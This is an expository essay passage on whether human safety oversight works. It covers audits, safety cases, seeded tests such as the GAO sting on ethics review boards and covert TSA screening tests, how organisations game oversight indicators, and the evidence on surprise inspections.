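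Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) point out in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* that paperwork can be useful for reasons unrelated to danger, such as meeting a contractual requirement so that work can go ahead. Hutchinson's example is a builder who cannot start on a site until the client has received an emergency response plan. The builder may get better at handling emergencies by writing the plan, or may just copy the last one, but work can begin either way.

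He also describes research by Jop Havinga and Rae on "take fives", cards on which workers at a large utility company are meant to assess the hazards before each job. Some workers filled in the whole week's cards at the start of the week. The cards seldom changed a decision and often justified what the workers had already planned to do. As at the children's hospital, a manager who counted completed cards would have seen excellent compliance despite these problems.

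### Audits before accidents

Audits look worse still in reports on major accidents. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 such reports for things investigators said an audit could have done but did not, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure. Some auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, and others did little about a known problem that was getting worse. People in some organisations were confused about what the audit was for. Auditors also concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations, or "failed silently" by missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

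An audit that fails silently may do more damage than no audit, because managers who have just received a good report have less reason to worry. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity provides assurance that the evidence does not warrant.

Accident reports are limited evidence about audits because when an audit prevents an accident, there is no accident to investigate. Investigators also have hindsight, which makes it much easier to pick out the warning that mattered. Hutchinson told Kell that he had searched thousands of investigation reports and that very few mentioned audits. He could not tell whether audits had played no part in the other accidents or whether the investigators had not thought to ask about them. The 44 reports therefore show how audits can fail, but not how often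 they do.

Despite his findings, Hutchinson now thinks that audits probably do more good than harm overall, though perhaps not the good people expect. He began his research after an external auditor spoke to fewer than a handful of people in a few hours and announced that the organisation had a problem with its culture. He became more sympathetic after interviewing auditors, who complained that they had only two days for a visit, that they didn't know the work well, and that companies put on a show for them. He suggests that boards ask their members what they think an audit does. Members who think it only checks compliance with written procedures are probably right, but if they think it tests whether the precautions work, somebody should find out whether it does.

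### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Many were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA had left the inspection to a Pakistani subcontractor.

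A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson and in 2020 sentenced two men to death for it. This changes who was to blame for starting the fire, but a fire safety auditor still needs to check that people can get out however a fire starts. The exits may have been open on the day of the inspection and locked on other days. The barred windows are harder to explain that way, since a factory is unlikely to remove the bars for an inspection.

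The certificate was useful to the factory whether or not it was accurate, because foreign clothing brands wanted evidence of decent conditions and had few ways to check. The case shows that a factory could hold a certificate covering fire safety even though hundreds of people inside could not escape a fire, and that the buyers who relied on the certificate had no way to tell. One factory cannot show that certified factories are no safer than others on average.

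### Do safety cases work?

Nobody has good evidence either way. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for serious research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would improve safety more if spent on something else, and found very little. All three work at the University of York, where much of the modern method was developed, so they had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Hawkins has since proposed a better way to write safety cases.

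The main earlier review of whether safety cases are effective relied entirely on interviews with practitioners about their own experience and on published literature, little of which was systematic. The York researchers described accounts of big projects that used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes". The Nimrod is also an anecdote, and critics of safety cases have no more controlled studies to cite than defenders do.

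It is hard to see how anyone could study whether safety cases reduce harm. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share their data. Ideally, one team would design a signalling system with a safety case and another would design the same system without one, but no manager will pay for it twice. Even if one did, serious accidents might be too rare to show which system was safer.

Habli and colleagues would also rather compare safety cases with an alternative, such as detailed technical standards that tell engineers exactly what to do, than ask the usual question of whether a safety case has any effect. It certainly has some effect, because it costs money that could have gone to testing or better equipment, and at worst it persuades engineers that they have done something valuable when they have not. Habli and colleagues also want researchers to work out how a safety case is supposed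 to help. If it helps because engineers understand a system better after struggling to write an argument about it, then software that writes the argument for them could produce a tidier document but remove that benefit.

The York researchers note that a lack of evidence does not show that safety cases fail. Most safety activities have never been properly tested. But a regulator that accepts a safety case is relying on the quality of that particular argument, and has no record showing that organisations with safety cases have fewer accidents.

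### Which checks helped?

The surgical checklist has the best results of any check described here, and it differs from the audits in ways that could explain this. Several of its items protect the patient directly, such as giving an antibiotic or marking the correct knee. The people using it are with the patient and can fix a problem immediately. When an auditor finds an unsigned plan, the problem is only indirectly connected to any injury, and the organisation may respond just by signing the plan.

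It also seems to matter whether someone besides the people doing the check verifies that they did it. Researchers were watching at the eight hospitals, whereas Ontario relied on the hospitals' own reports.

These inferences are weak because nobody has varied these features one at a time in a single checklist, and operating theatres differ from building sites in many other ways. Surgery may look better partly because researchers can count its deaths and complications. If somebody measured audits as carefully, a few might turn out to work well. Randomised trials of inspections and of how auditors are paid provide firmer evidence on some of these questions.

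A completed form is poor evidence that anybody did the check. This conclusion is much more secure, because it comes from watching the same people whose records were examined. Anyone who wants to know whether a hospital uses its checklist has to send someone to watch operations, as a few observers did for 142 of them.

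## How can an outsider tell whether an oversight body has real authority?

Outsiders can rarely watch an oversight body at work the way researchers watched those 142 operations. They usually have its charter, a list of members and some of its decisions. The charter describes the body's stop power on paper, which can be very different from what the body does. For example, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for airport security, has rules on screening airport workers. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the agency failed to enforce those rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices.

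A record of stopping things is better evidence that an oversight body has real authority, especially if a stop cost somebody important a lot of money. Even this can mislead, because a body that acts on obvious dangers may still let an ambiguous one through, as NASA's reviews did. Many bodies have hardly ever stopped anything, and it isn't clear what that shows about their authority.

### Fifty approvals out of fifty

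Suppose a board has approved its last 50 proposals, and an outsider who hadn't seen this record thought the board equally likely to be working or ceremonial. A ceremonial board approves everything. If a working board would reject 5% of proposals, it would approve 50 in a row with probability 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. The chance that the board is ceremonial is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.077), or about 93%.

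If a working board would reject only 1% of proposals, it would approve 50 in a row about 60% of the time. The chance that this board is ceremonial then falls to about 62%, so the record that was damning in the other case is nearly useless as evidence here. An outsider usually doesn't know which case applies, because the rejection rate depends on how many bad proposals people submit as well as on how many the board catches.

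One objection is that deterrence can leave a very strict board with little to reject, because applicants who fear it will fix their bad proposals or never send them. Its record could then be identical to that of a very lazy board.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on government requests for surveillance, approves more than 99% of applications each year, according to *More FISC Details* (Wakeman, 2013). In its defense, the court told senators in a letter that this figure leaves out applications that the government altered or withheld, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters ended in substantive changes to the information the government had provided or to the powers the court granted.

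The letter is decent evidence that somebody was reading the applications. But the 24.4% includes both requests for more information and cuts to wiretaps, and the first is a milder response than the second. The letter also said that the court's legal staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, as Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out. The government lawyers may have been learning what the judges would refuse, or the two sides may have become too close. An outsider would need to see the drafts to tell.

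Deterrence can reasonably explain a clean record, but a board could use it to excuse any record. A board that deters people should be able to produce evidence, such as withdrawn applications or early drafts that were more dangerous than the final versions. Deterrence is also less plausible if applicants can take a rejected proposal to another board.

### Planting a fault

In a seeded test, a tester gives a checker a known fault or a fictitious case to see whether the checker catches it. This avoids the problem of deterrence because the tester supplies the bad proposal.

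Suppose a working board catches 80% of planted faults, a ceremonial board catches 5%, and an outsider starts out thinking a board is equally likely to be either. If the board misses one planted fault, the chance that it is ceremonial rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If it catches the fault, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. If working boards reject 1% of ordinary proposals and ceremonial boards reject none, the outsider would have to see about 155 approvals in a row to learn as much as from one miss.

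These figures depend on the planted fault being reasonably easy to spot. If a working board would catch it only 20% of the time, one miss raises the chance that the board is ceremonial from 50% to just 54%. The figures also depend on the starting odds. If an outsider initially thought that only one board in four was ceremonial, one miss at the original rates would raise the chance to about 61%, and a second would raise it to 88%.

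### The fictitious medical device

In the United States, an ethics review board must approve most medical research on people before it starts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three private boards in an investigation that ended in March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher and a gel to be left inside women after surgery, and sent the boards a plan to test the gel on patients.

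Two boards rejected the plan. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record incisions. The investigators had no medical expertise and gave up. A member of one of the two boards later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB, approved it by seven votes to none.

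In its minutes, Coast described the gel as "probably very safe" and said that no risk assessment was required. The board had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the product, though it could have checked this in an online database. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), one doctor on the board had wondered whether the claim was true but told his colleagues that the answer would not affect his recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted without reading the full plan.

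A congressman who had gone through Coast's documents said the company had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed in five years, with only one dissent in 2,492 individual votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count, saying the company had approved more studies than that and had later reversed some approvals after audits.

If we accept the congressman's figures and start from even odds, the chance that Coast was ceremonial is about 97% if a working board would reject 1% of proposals, but about 59% if it would reject only one in a thousand. The conclusion we can draw from 356 approvals therefore depends on how often a good board would reject proposals. There is much less doubt about what a good board would have done with the fictitious gel, because two other boards saw the same plan and rejected it.

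GAO's test covered only three boards, too few to show how common the problem was. GAO also picked boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork, so they may have been laxer than average. An FDA official told the hearing that a real trial of such a device would also have needed the FDA's permission, so Coast's approval alone might not have put patients at risk.

None of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence, even though it was dated 1990 and supposedly came from Virginia, where doctors must renew their licences every two years. Two of the boards did notice the danger to patients, so passing a seeded test is weak evidence that a board would catch other kinds of fault.

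The test led the FDA to put an indefinite hold on Coast's operations, according to The Scientist's *FDA censures lax IRB* (2009). Coast then announced that it would close and transfer its trials, reportedly about 300 of them (CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*). BioWorld reported that before the announcement, Dueber had complained that the "charade" cost the company more than $100,000 and led to the loss of at least five jobs.

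Such tests can also be legally risky. CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* set out the argument that the sting could be illegal without a court order or Justice Department involvement, because it might break laws against fraud and false credentials. Congress and GAO maintained that they had the authority. A journalist or academic doing the same would be in a weaker position, so lawmakers who want seeded tests should probably say who may run them.

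### Covert tests at airports

In 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security tested whether screeners at eight airports of different sizes would find prohibited items. The department's inspector general, John Roth, testified that the results were consistently "disappointing and troubling" (Roth (2015), in *TSA*). The government classified the figures, but officials briefed on them said that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*. The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, did not confirm the number.

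John Pistole, an earlier head of the TSA, objected in 2013 that covert testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew exactly how the screeners worked. His objection is fair for some tests, since a miss means little if even a good screener would have missed the item, but it doesn't explain the 2015 results very well. Roth said his testers were auditors without any special knowledge or training. If screeners had even a 20% chance of catching each item, and the tests were independent, they would catch three or fewer items in only about one of every 6,000 rounds of 70 tests.

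The screeners' catch rate was about 4%, close to the 5% assumed above for a ceremonial board, but they may have been trying hard. Roth blamed technology and procedures as well as human error, which sounds more like incapacity than ceremony. A seeded test alone cannot distinguish the two. It also doesn't measure how many attackers the checkpoints deter. A checkpoint that catches little can still deter people who don't know that, which is a reason to keep the results secret, although secrecy also protects the agency from embarrassment.

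After tests revealed security failures at the TSA, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned the agency's acting head and ordered retraining (GBH, *Head of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures*, 2015). Finding the failures and punishing an official did not fix them, and four years later the inspector general's office was still reporting "persistent and troubling problems" (DHS OIG, 2019).

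### Signs that don't require a test

Most outsiders can't plant anything, so they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the body can see raw records and talk to staff without asking permission. Roth's office compared a list of more than 900,000 airport workers with an intelligence database and found 73 people with active credentials whose entries carried terrorism-related codes. The TSA had not known this because it did not receive all of those codes. Roth's auditors needed 18 months to get authorisation for the comparison. A body that sees only what managers choose to show it would not have found them. But access only helps if somebody uses it. QinetiQ, for example, signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

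It also matters who appoints, pays and can dismiss the members. Coast sent prospective customers a coupon for a free review, supposedly worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study". On the coupon, Coast reminded them that they could use another board at the same time. The FDA had considered making researchers disclose earlier rejections, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw little evidence that researchers shopped around for approval. Dueber said that Coast's board members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income.

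Coast had an obvious incentive to be lenient, but that doesn't show that anyone there acted on it. The two boards that rejected the gel were also private and also charged GAO for their reviews. Funding probably matters more when it all comes from one source. A board with hundreds of customers can survive losing one, but a committee whose members all depend on the same chief executive may be unable to say no even once.

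An outsider can easily overestimate a body's technical competence from its list of members. Five of Coast's seven members had medical backgrounds. The questions a body asks are a better guide, because they show whether anyone understood the proposal. Coast mainly asked the investigators to rewrite their consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, which they did with information from the internet. The investigators could not answer the other two boards' questions. A long list of questions can be padding, so an outsider should look for ones that would be hard to answer if the proposal were unsafe.

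An outsider can sometimes find out what happened to a dissenter, such as the lone dissenter in Coast's vote, by comparing membership lists from before and after the disagreement. If dissenters keep leaving, that is a bad sign, though people also leave boards because they retire or move. Unanimous votes are ambiguous too, since members may settle their disagreements before voting. Confidential surveys, like Boeing's survey of its representatives, can reach people who never dissented openly, but a company can choose not to conduct or publish them.

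Minor findings can mean that an organisation is safe or that its oversight body is looking in the wrong places. FDA inspectors had visited Coast several times before the sting. They typically followed two or three studies through the board's files and found minor violations. In 2008 the FDA issued a warning letter because the previous chief executive had let somebody with only a high school education carry out a fast-track review. That was a real fault, but the inspectors had not discovered that the full board approved things without reading them. Minor findings become suspicious when an accident or an outside test reveals a much worse problem that was there during the inspection.

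Outsiders can also ask what happened to each finding. In 2015 the TSA set up a process for fixing weaknesses exposed by its covert tests. Inspectors submitted nine, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none of them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). In some cases the TSA took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. GAO recommended setting deadlines, and the TSA wrote some into the charter for the process, including 60 days to name a responsible office. GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented, which did not require the TSA to have fixed any of the nine weaknesses.

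GAO had also found that covert tests run by airport staff were unreliable. It closed the related recommendation after the TSA had trained special teams, standardised the test items and collected the first results from a new national programme. This changed the system, but it counts the same as the new charter in a tally showing all nine of GAO's recommendations closed. Sometimes a new document is the remedy, for instance when staff were following a dangerous instruction. Otherwise, an outsider should ask what a screener or mechanic now does differently.

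Recurring findings are another warning sign. In 2008, GAO urged the TSA to record why screeners failed covert tests, and the agency agreed. Eleven years later, GAO found that some testers recorded the same cause by default whenever they had ruled out the other two on their form.

The last sign is whether bad news reaches the people in charge before they decide. About five months after the board approved the device company's plan, a team at Coast established that the company didn't exist. This took only a few hours once Congress started asking questions. The TSA's own covert tests had already produced results much like the inspector general's, Roth told Congress in testimony reported by Defense Daily. Yet Johnson ordered his changes only after the inspector general briefed the department.

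An outsider can often check whether an oversight body has real authority by comparing the date of its report with the date of the decision the report was meant to inform. A review dated a week after a launch cannot have affected the launch, but an earlier date doesn't prove that the review had any influence, because the managers may have already made up their minds. This check can also miss warnings given by telephone, which may leave no dated record.

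Several of these signs can have the same cause. For example, if nobody on a board reads the proposals, it will approve everything, record no dissent and ask only easy questions. An outsider who multiplied the odds for each sign as if they were independent would become far too confident.

### What happens once people know the indicators

Once an organisation knows how outsiders will judge its oversight body, it can improve those indicators without giving the body more authority. A board criticised for approving everything could reject a few hopeless proposals each year. It could also recruit a distinguished professor who rarely attends, or write more argument into the minutes. A 2007 complaint to the government alleged that Coast had backdated documents and changed the minutes of board meetings. The FDA looked into the allegations, but its warning letter cited other faults.

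Seeded tests can be gamed too, especially when the people being tested help run them. GAO analysed about 15,600 of the TSA's covert tests from 2017 and early 2018. At passenger checkpoints, screeners did better in tests run by staff at their own airport than in tests run by headquarters, by a wider margin than the TSA's own standard allowed. GAO saw practices at some airports that could alert screeners to a test. The TSA had been reporting the airports' higher figures to the White House budget office as a measure of screeners' performance.

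Warning an oversight body about a test can make the test nearly worthless. Suppose a ceremonial body that knows a test is coming catches 70% of planted faults, while a working body catches 90%. If a body catches a planted fault, the chance that it is ceremonial falls only from 50% to about 44%, compared with 6% when the test was a surprise.

In 2018 the TSA began judging senior managers partly on whether the results of airports' own tests were close enough to those of tests run by headquarters. The gap had generally narrowed by the first half of that year. Airports may have started running more realistic tests, which was the purpose of the rule. In principle, though, a manager could also narrow the gap by making sure screeners recognised the testers from headquarters.

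An oversight body may also fix only the weaknesses that the last test exposed. After the sting, Coast began checking that companies existed, that doctors had valid licences and that the FDA had cleared the products it was told about. These sensible changes would have exposed GAO's invented company, but they would do little to stop a dangerous proposal from a real company with a licensed doctor. The next tester would need to plant a different kind of fault, perhaps with the help of a real research company.

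The indicators that best resist gaming are about as hard to fake as to earn. A company can easily add a professor to a board's list of members, but a decision that kept a profitable product off the market for six months is much harder to fake, because the company really does lose the money. It is also hard to fake success in an unannounced test where outsiders hide varied faults among ordinary proposals, because the board can dependably catch them only by reading the proposals carefully, as it is supposed to do anyway. Surprise inspections and independent repeats of an audit rely on the same idea, which was missing from the FAA's comparison of its own inspectors with Boeing's.

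A government can announce that it runs seeded tests and still keep them effective, as long as the details stay secret. The announcement may help, because a board that knows any proposal could be fictitious has a reason to read every one. Publishing the scores is harder when they could help an attacker, as with airport screening. DHS OIG told Congress that its oversight depends on being able to issue detailed public reports, but the public knows about the 67 failures only because somebody told a reporter.

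## Do surprise inspections and other adversarial designs work?

A seeded test works because the checker does not know which case was planted. Unannounced inspections apply the same idea to an organisation, which has to stay in order all the time because nobody there knows when the inspector will come. A simple economic model, based on Gary Becker's 1968 work, shows how much an inspectorate can lose by giving warning.

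Suppose a factory gains g by breaking a rule for a month, perhaps by leaving a filter switched off. An inspector comes in that month with probability p and, once there, detects the violation with probability d. If the inspector catches it, the factory loses F in fines, lost orders and repairs. The expected loss from breaking the rule is p × d × F, so compliance pays when that loss is at least g.

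If g is 1, F is 20 and d is 0.5, the inspector only needs to come in 10% of months for compliance to break even, because 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1. If the inspectorate phones ahead, the factory switches the filter on before the visit, and d falls to 0.05, the inspector would have to come every month to get the same result. The regulator could instead keep the old schedule and raise F from 20 to 200, but the courts might not allow such a large penalty and a small company might not be able to pay it.

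The model treats a violation as a choice made for gain. But the people who rated the Nimrod's hazard H73 "Tolerable" seem to have believed the aircraft was safe, and a bigger penalty does little about a danger nobody on site has recognised. An inspector might still help by pointing it out. The model also assumes that people at the site roughly know p and d, that the inspector reports what he finds, and that somebody then imposes the penalty. It uses a single value of d for every fault, although a day's warning helps a kitchen with a warm fridge far more than one without a fire escape.

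### What a warning is worth

In May 2020, health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video to protect people there from COVID-19. They had to schedule these inspections in advance, while most other food businesses in the county still received surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) uses this difference to compare 505 establishments that switched to video with 9,663 that did not.

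A video inspection gives the kitchen advance warning and also limits what the inspector can see. To isolate the effect of the warning, Makofske looked at five rules that inspectors check with a thermometer or chemical test strips in both formats, such as the rule on keeping cold food cold. Inspectors found 53% fewer violations of these rules by video than he would have expected from the kitchens' earlier records and surprise visits elsewhere. This drop disappeared entirely when inspectors came back in person.

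Violations of all kinds fell by 41% in the video inspections. In the first surprise visits afterwards, inspectors found 28% more violations than before the pandemic. The kitchens had apparently become more careless once they expected a warning, as the model predicts.

If the 53% fall were entirely due to worse detection, d in the factory example would drop from 0.5 to about 0.24, and the inspector would have to visit in 21% of months instead of 10%. This drop is much smaller than one to 0.05, but few inspectorates have the staff to double their visits.

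Even a very short warning seems to help restaurants do better on inspections. In Las Vegas, an inspector will often check several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one trip. The first restaurant is surprised, but the others have probably heard that the inspector is in the building. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, compared results from different days at each of 1,312 restaurants. When inspectors came to a restaurant first, they gave it 21% more demerits and found 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference was concentrated in faults that staff can fix quickly. A restaurant with some warning got rid of about a quarter of the critical violations that an inspector would otherwise have found.

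### Do inspections prevent injuries?

An inspector can find more faults without making anybody safer, so studies that count injuries are useful. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies that the agency had not chosen. The inspected companies later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

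The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that employers have to keep. As Levine (2012) explained to a congressional committee, inspectors often find that a company's log is incomplete and make the company keep a better one, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries when it has only led the company to record more of them.

The study falls a little short of the clinical trial Levine compared it to, because the researchers did not have the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample and had to find matching companies themselves. Some of these companies may have been on the agency's list but not inspected because an inspector used his discretion to skip them. The US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason, although it noted that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

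The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This comparison probably understates an inspection's effect, because inspectors never reached about 20% of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The 3% figure is more trustworthy because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance, but both estimates show fewer injuries with inspections.

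American workplace inspectors normally arrive without warning, but these studies compared inspected companies with uninspected ones. They are good evidence that inspections prevent some injuries, although they cannot show how many injuries an announced inspection would have prevented.

### Auditors who tell the truth

The assumption that inspectors report what they find was badly wrong in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when collecting and analysing the samples properly could cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably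 making up readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

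Towards the end of the trial, the researchers arranged back-checks at plants under the old system too. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about a third as many excessive readings as the back-checks found under the old system, and about 86% as many under the new one. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring better auditors cannot alone explain the improvement.

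Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants that were far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But random assignment, central payment and back-checks probably depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needed the plant's business next year would have a reason to be lenient even with back-checks. The auditors still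 arranged their visits in advance, and only the back-checks, which were meant to catch auditors rather than plants, came as a surprise.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment that tested a simpler reform, sending more government inspectors. The experiment doubled the rate of inspection at some Gujarat plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, although these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Counting inspections and citations would therefore have made the reform look more successful than it was. The regulator had already been using its own judgement to inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits it chose itself reduced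 pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

### When surprise made no difference

The most direct test of surprise inspections found no clear advantage over announced ones. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a randomised trial at 23 public hospitals in Denmark. Every hospital was given a date for a meeting with the surveyors and expected the survey on the two days before it. The surveyors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

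The surveyors checked 113 indicators in each department they inspected, such as whether staff identified patients correctly and gave medicines safely. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of checks when the survey was a surprise and 96.5% when they had notice. After adjustment, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The most likely explanation is that poor results would not have hurt the hospitals. Denmark normally publishes hospitals' accreditation status, but the organisers had agreed not to publish the trial's results or let them affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that the hospitals with notice therefore had no formal reason to prepare and may have chosen not to. In the model, F was close to zero, and a site that faces no penalty for its faults gains nothing from a warning.

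The trial also doesn't rule out a large effect. Hospitals with notice failed only about 3.5% of checks, so a small difference in percentage points could be a large relative difference in faults. The results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6% in surprise inspections, which would easily include an effect as large as the one in Las Vegas. They do rule out a doubling, which is roughly what Makofske found for his five rules in Arizona.

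These findings are easier to reconcile given what each site stood to lose. Inspectors in Arizona could suspend a kitchen's permit, and the county put their reports online. The worst polluters in Gujarat could lose their electricity. The Danish hospitals, by contrast, were taking part in a study. Surprise seems to matter most when a site can hide a fault quickly and would face consequences if an inspector saw it. When auditors work for the plants they audit, surprise visits are unlikely to achieve much until somebody changes the auditors' incentives.

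### Nuclear plants and drug factories

Some regulators make surprise part of their routine work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, makes random inspections at short notice at some plants that produce reactor fuel. The operator regularly sends declarations of the plant's contents to an electronic mailbox, and inspectors measure a sample of the items when they arrive. Declarations cannot be changed once sent, so an operator who wants to lie must do so before knowing whether anyone will check.

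Most countries have also accepted an additional protocol that lets the agency's inspectors ask to see other parts of a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Unlike a tray of chicken that is too warm, a building contaminated with enriched uranium probably can't be put right in two hours, because inspectors can detect traces by wiping surfaces with a cloth. The inspections can therefore work even with some notice.

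The protocol was a response to Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. Some of the secret work took place at a complex they visited, but even an unannounced inspection could have missed it if the inspectors had gone to the wrong building.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids the problem of advance notice by stationing resident inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. They can enter the control room at any hour, and federal rules forbid the plant to tell its staff that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors who work beside the same people every day may become their friends, as happened in the offshore oil industry, so the commission limits how long a resident can stay at one plant and also sends inspectors from its regional offices.

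Resident inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The damage had been growing for years. Nobody could examine the lid while the reactor was running, and the commission had recently let the company delay an inspection by several weeks, relying partly on the company's own account of the lid's condition.

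Regulators may give more notice when inspections are inconvenient, as the FDA has done with foreign drug factories. It usually inspects American factories without warning but has given foreign ones as much as 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The agency announced nearly 90% of its foreign inspections in advance in the 2023 fiscal year (White & Case's *FDA Foreign Inspections*). In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad, building on a pilot programme in India and China. It makes about 3,000 foreign inspections and 12,000 domestic ones a year, according to Food Safety Tech's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*.

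Twelve weeks' notice gives a factory time to repair equipment, retrain staff or rewrite records, so surprise could plausibly make a bigger difference here than in a restaurant. If it does, inspectors should find serious faults at foreign factories more often at first, then less often as the factories adjust. But the agency is short of inspectors and has a backlog. If the extra effort of surprise visits meant it could make only half as many, each visit would have to be twice as likely to detect a violation to keep the overall chance of detection (p × d) the same.

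### Virtual inspections at United Airlines

The FAA has the same shortage of inspectors. In February 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that understaffing, high turnover and improper use of virtual inspections had hindered the agency's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines (Yamat, 2026). A third of the posts in the responsible office were vacant. In 2024 the office carried out 109 of its 273 inspections virtually (AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks*).

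Under FAA policy, inspectors should postpone an inspection they cannot do on site. But managers told some of them to inspect remotely because there was not enough staff or travel money, according to Aviation A2Z's *Federal Review Finds FAA Lacks Staff for United Airlines Maintenance Checks* (2026). In the sample the inspector general's auditors reviewed, inspectors had marked many items "not observable".

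Under the policy, a postponed inspection leaves a gap in the records, which gives somebody a reason to ask for more inspectors. A virtual inspection would find more than no inspection, but it would also fill that gap. Anyone who only counted inspections would think the FAA had examined United 273 times in 2024. In the model, virtual inspections lower d while p appears unchanged.

The Arizona study doesn't show how far it fell, because the study covered kitchens, which are not much like aircraft. Thermometer readings in a kitchen were easy to check by video, but a crack behind an aircraft panel is harder to see on a screen, particularly if an airline employee is holding the camera. The inspectors deserve credit for honestly recording items as "not observable", and those entries gave the auditors a way to discover the problem.

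The FAA agreed with most of the recommendations and planned changes to staffing and surveillance through 2026. It had not yet carried out all the recommendations it had received since 2019 to improve its reviews of airlines' safety systems and data, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026).

### Will people stop reporting problems?

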